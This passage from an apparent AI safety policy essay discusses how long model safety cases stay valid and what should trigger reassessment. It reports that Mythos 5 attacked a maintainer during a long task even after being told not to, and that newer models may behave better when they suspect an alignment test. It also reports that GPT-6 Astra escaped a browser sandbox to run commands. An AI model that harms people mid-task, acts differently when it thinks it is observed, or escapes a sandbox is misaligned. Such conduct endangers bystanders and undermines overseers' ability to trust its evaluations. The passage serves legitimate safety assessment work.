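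The scores of zero also need careful interpretation. GPT-5.5 held back mostly because it expected practical obstacles, such as difficulty creating an account. Its score might rise in a setting where attacking is easier, even if the model stays the same. Opus 5.5 gave better reasons for not attacking. But if it had about 330 runs, the number suggested by Mythos 5.1's rate of 0.3%, zero attacks would still be consistent with a true rate of almost 1%.

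Järviniemi and colleagues also can't tell how much of the improvement in Anthropic's newer models is real. In 2% of runs, Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test. The newer models suspected this much more often and may have behaved better as a result. GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, stated in 89% of its runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so it might attack less often when it believes the consequences are real.

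Anthropic tested Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 in a simulation of a separate incident involving Mythos 5. Both did harm much less often than Mythos 5 had, but still at rates Anthropic calls concerning. A low score in AISI's scenarios therefore isn't enough to predict how a model will act in somewhat different ones.

In another experiment, Järviniemi and colleagues returned Mythos 5 to the moment before its July attack, with simulated tools. They added up to 16 statements to its summary of earlier work as evidence that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise. When they asked the model directly, it increasingly answered that an attack would harm someone and was out of bounds. When they let it continue the task, it attacked in every run, even with all 16 statements. After they told it in an added section not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

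A safety case based on the model's answers would have supported the wrong conclusion about its actions. Developers should therefore treat a move from answering questions to carrying out long tasks as a change in the conditions of use, and collect new evidence of safety under those conditions.

### Assessments with dates and limits

Anthropic already limits its safety claims to particular models. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the models the company had deployed as of summer 2025 and found a very low but not negligible risk that they would contribute to a catastrophe on their own initiative. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), this conclusion covered Opus 4 and 4.1, and future models within a stated scope.

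Anthropic's February 2026 risk report made a similar claim about the danger of AI automating research. METR (2026) describes this claim as covering Opus 4.6 "or a less capable Anthropic model". Including less capable models makes sense if the evidence is about ability, because a weaker model should not be able to do what a stronger one can't. It would not make sense for a claim about what models tend to do. In AISI's scenarios, for example, Opus 4.8 attacked more often than the newer Opus 5 and Opus 5.5.

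Other assessments cover a period instead of a named model. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. This kind of assessment covers everything in use at the time, including changes to scaffolds and monitoring that a model's name would not reveal. But readers later in the year have to judge how much still applies.

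In August 2026, Anthropic published a report on its models as of 15 July, in which it raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". METR published its review of that part of the report on 20 October, more than three months after the cut-off date. By then Anthropic had released Opus 5, which the report did not cover. AISI had also found important new evidence when it detected the Mythos 5 incident on 28 July.

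METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because its models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. METR gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. It described Anthropic's report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR came to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

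METR agreed with the rating mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. That reason weakens with every more capable model, which is what AI developers are trying to build. If METR had relied mainly on Anthropic's safeguards, its conclusion could have carried over to a stronger model, provided the safeguards still worked on it. The July incident did not refute the rating, which concerned catastrophes, but it weakened the case for relying on the models' good behaviour instead of their limited capability.

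Outside reviews don't have to take this long, since much of the evidence could be ready before a new model arrives. For its review of Opus 4.6, METR reused measurements, collected for other purposes, of the length of tasks that several Claude models could complete. Assessments of alignment and monitoring are harder to prepare in advance because they depend on confidential material and on the new model's behaviour.

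### What triggers a new assessment

Developers' policies list several kinds of change that call for a new assessment, and the clearest concern capability. Anthropic's October 2024 policy required a new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computation, a measure that includes better training methods, or after six months of accumulated improvements from later training. If effective computation grows 30-fold a year, the rate derived earlier from Epoch AI's figures, a fourfold increase takes about five months.

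Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and now commits to a risk report every three to six months. If it releases a significantly more capable model in between, it must publicly explain how that model affects the latest report's analysis. This is more flexible than a fixed multiple, but it depends on the company's judgement of what counts as "significantly".

OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra had reached its "critical" threshold for dangerous cybersecurity abilities after the model, among other things, broke out of a web browser's protections and ran commands on the underlying computer. OpenAI says that models at this level need safeguards during development as well as before release. This matters for keeping a safety case valid, because one written for release day would leave out the weeks or months before release when the company's own staff and agents use the model.

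OpenAI's April 2025 framework also requires the company to reassess a model when it lets customers train the model further, publishes its parameters or adds major features, if the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies join voluntarily, goes further by listing serious incidents as a reason to update a model's safety report. It also calls for companies to update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months.

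Sometimes a developer corrects its claims even though the model hasn't changed. OpenAI revised the alignment section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publishing it. The company explained further how its tests related to the model's training, and added that a lack of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in every setting. A dated list of changes at the top of the document lets readers see that the earlier version claimed more than the evidence supported.

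A trigger based only on capability would miss some important changes. The rate of attempted attacks in AISI's scenarios fell from 60% with Mythos 5 to 0.3% with Mythos 5.1. An equally large rise would call for a new safety case even if the model were no more capable. To detect such a rise, the developer would have to repeat its behavioural tests on every version, including apparently minor updates, in scenarios that the model does not recognise as tests.
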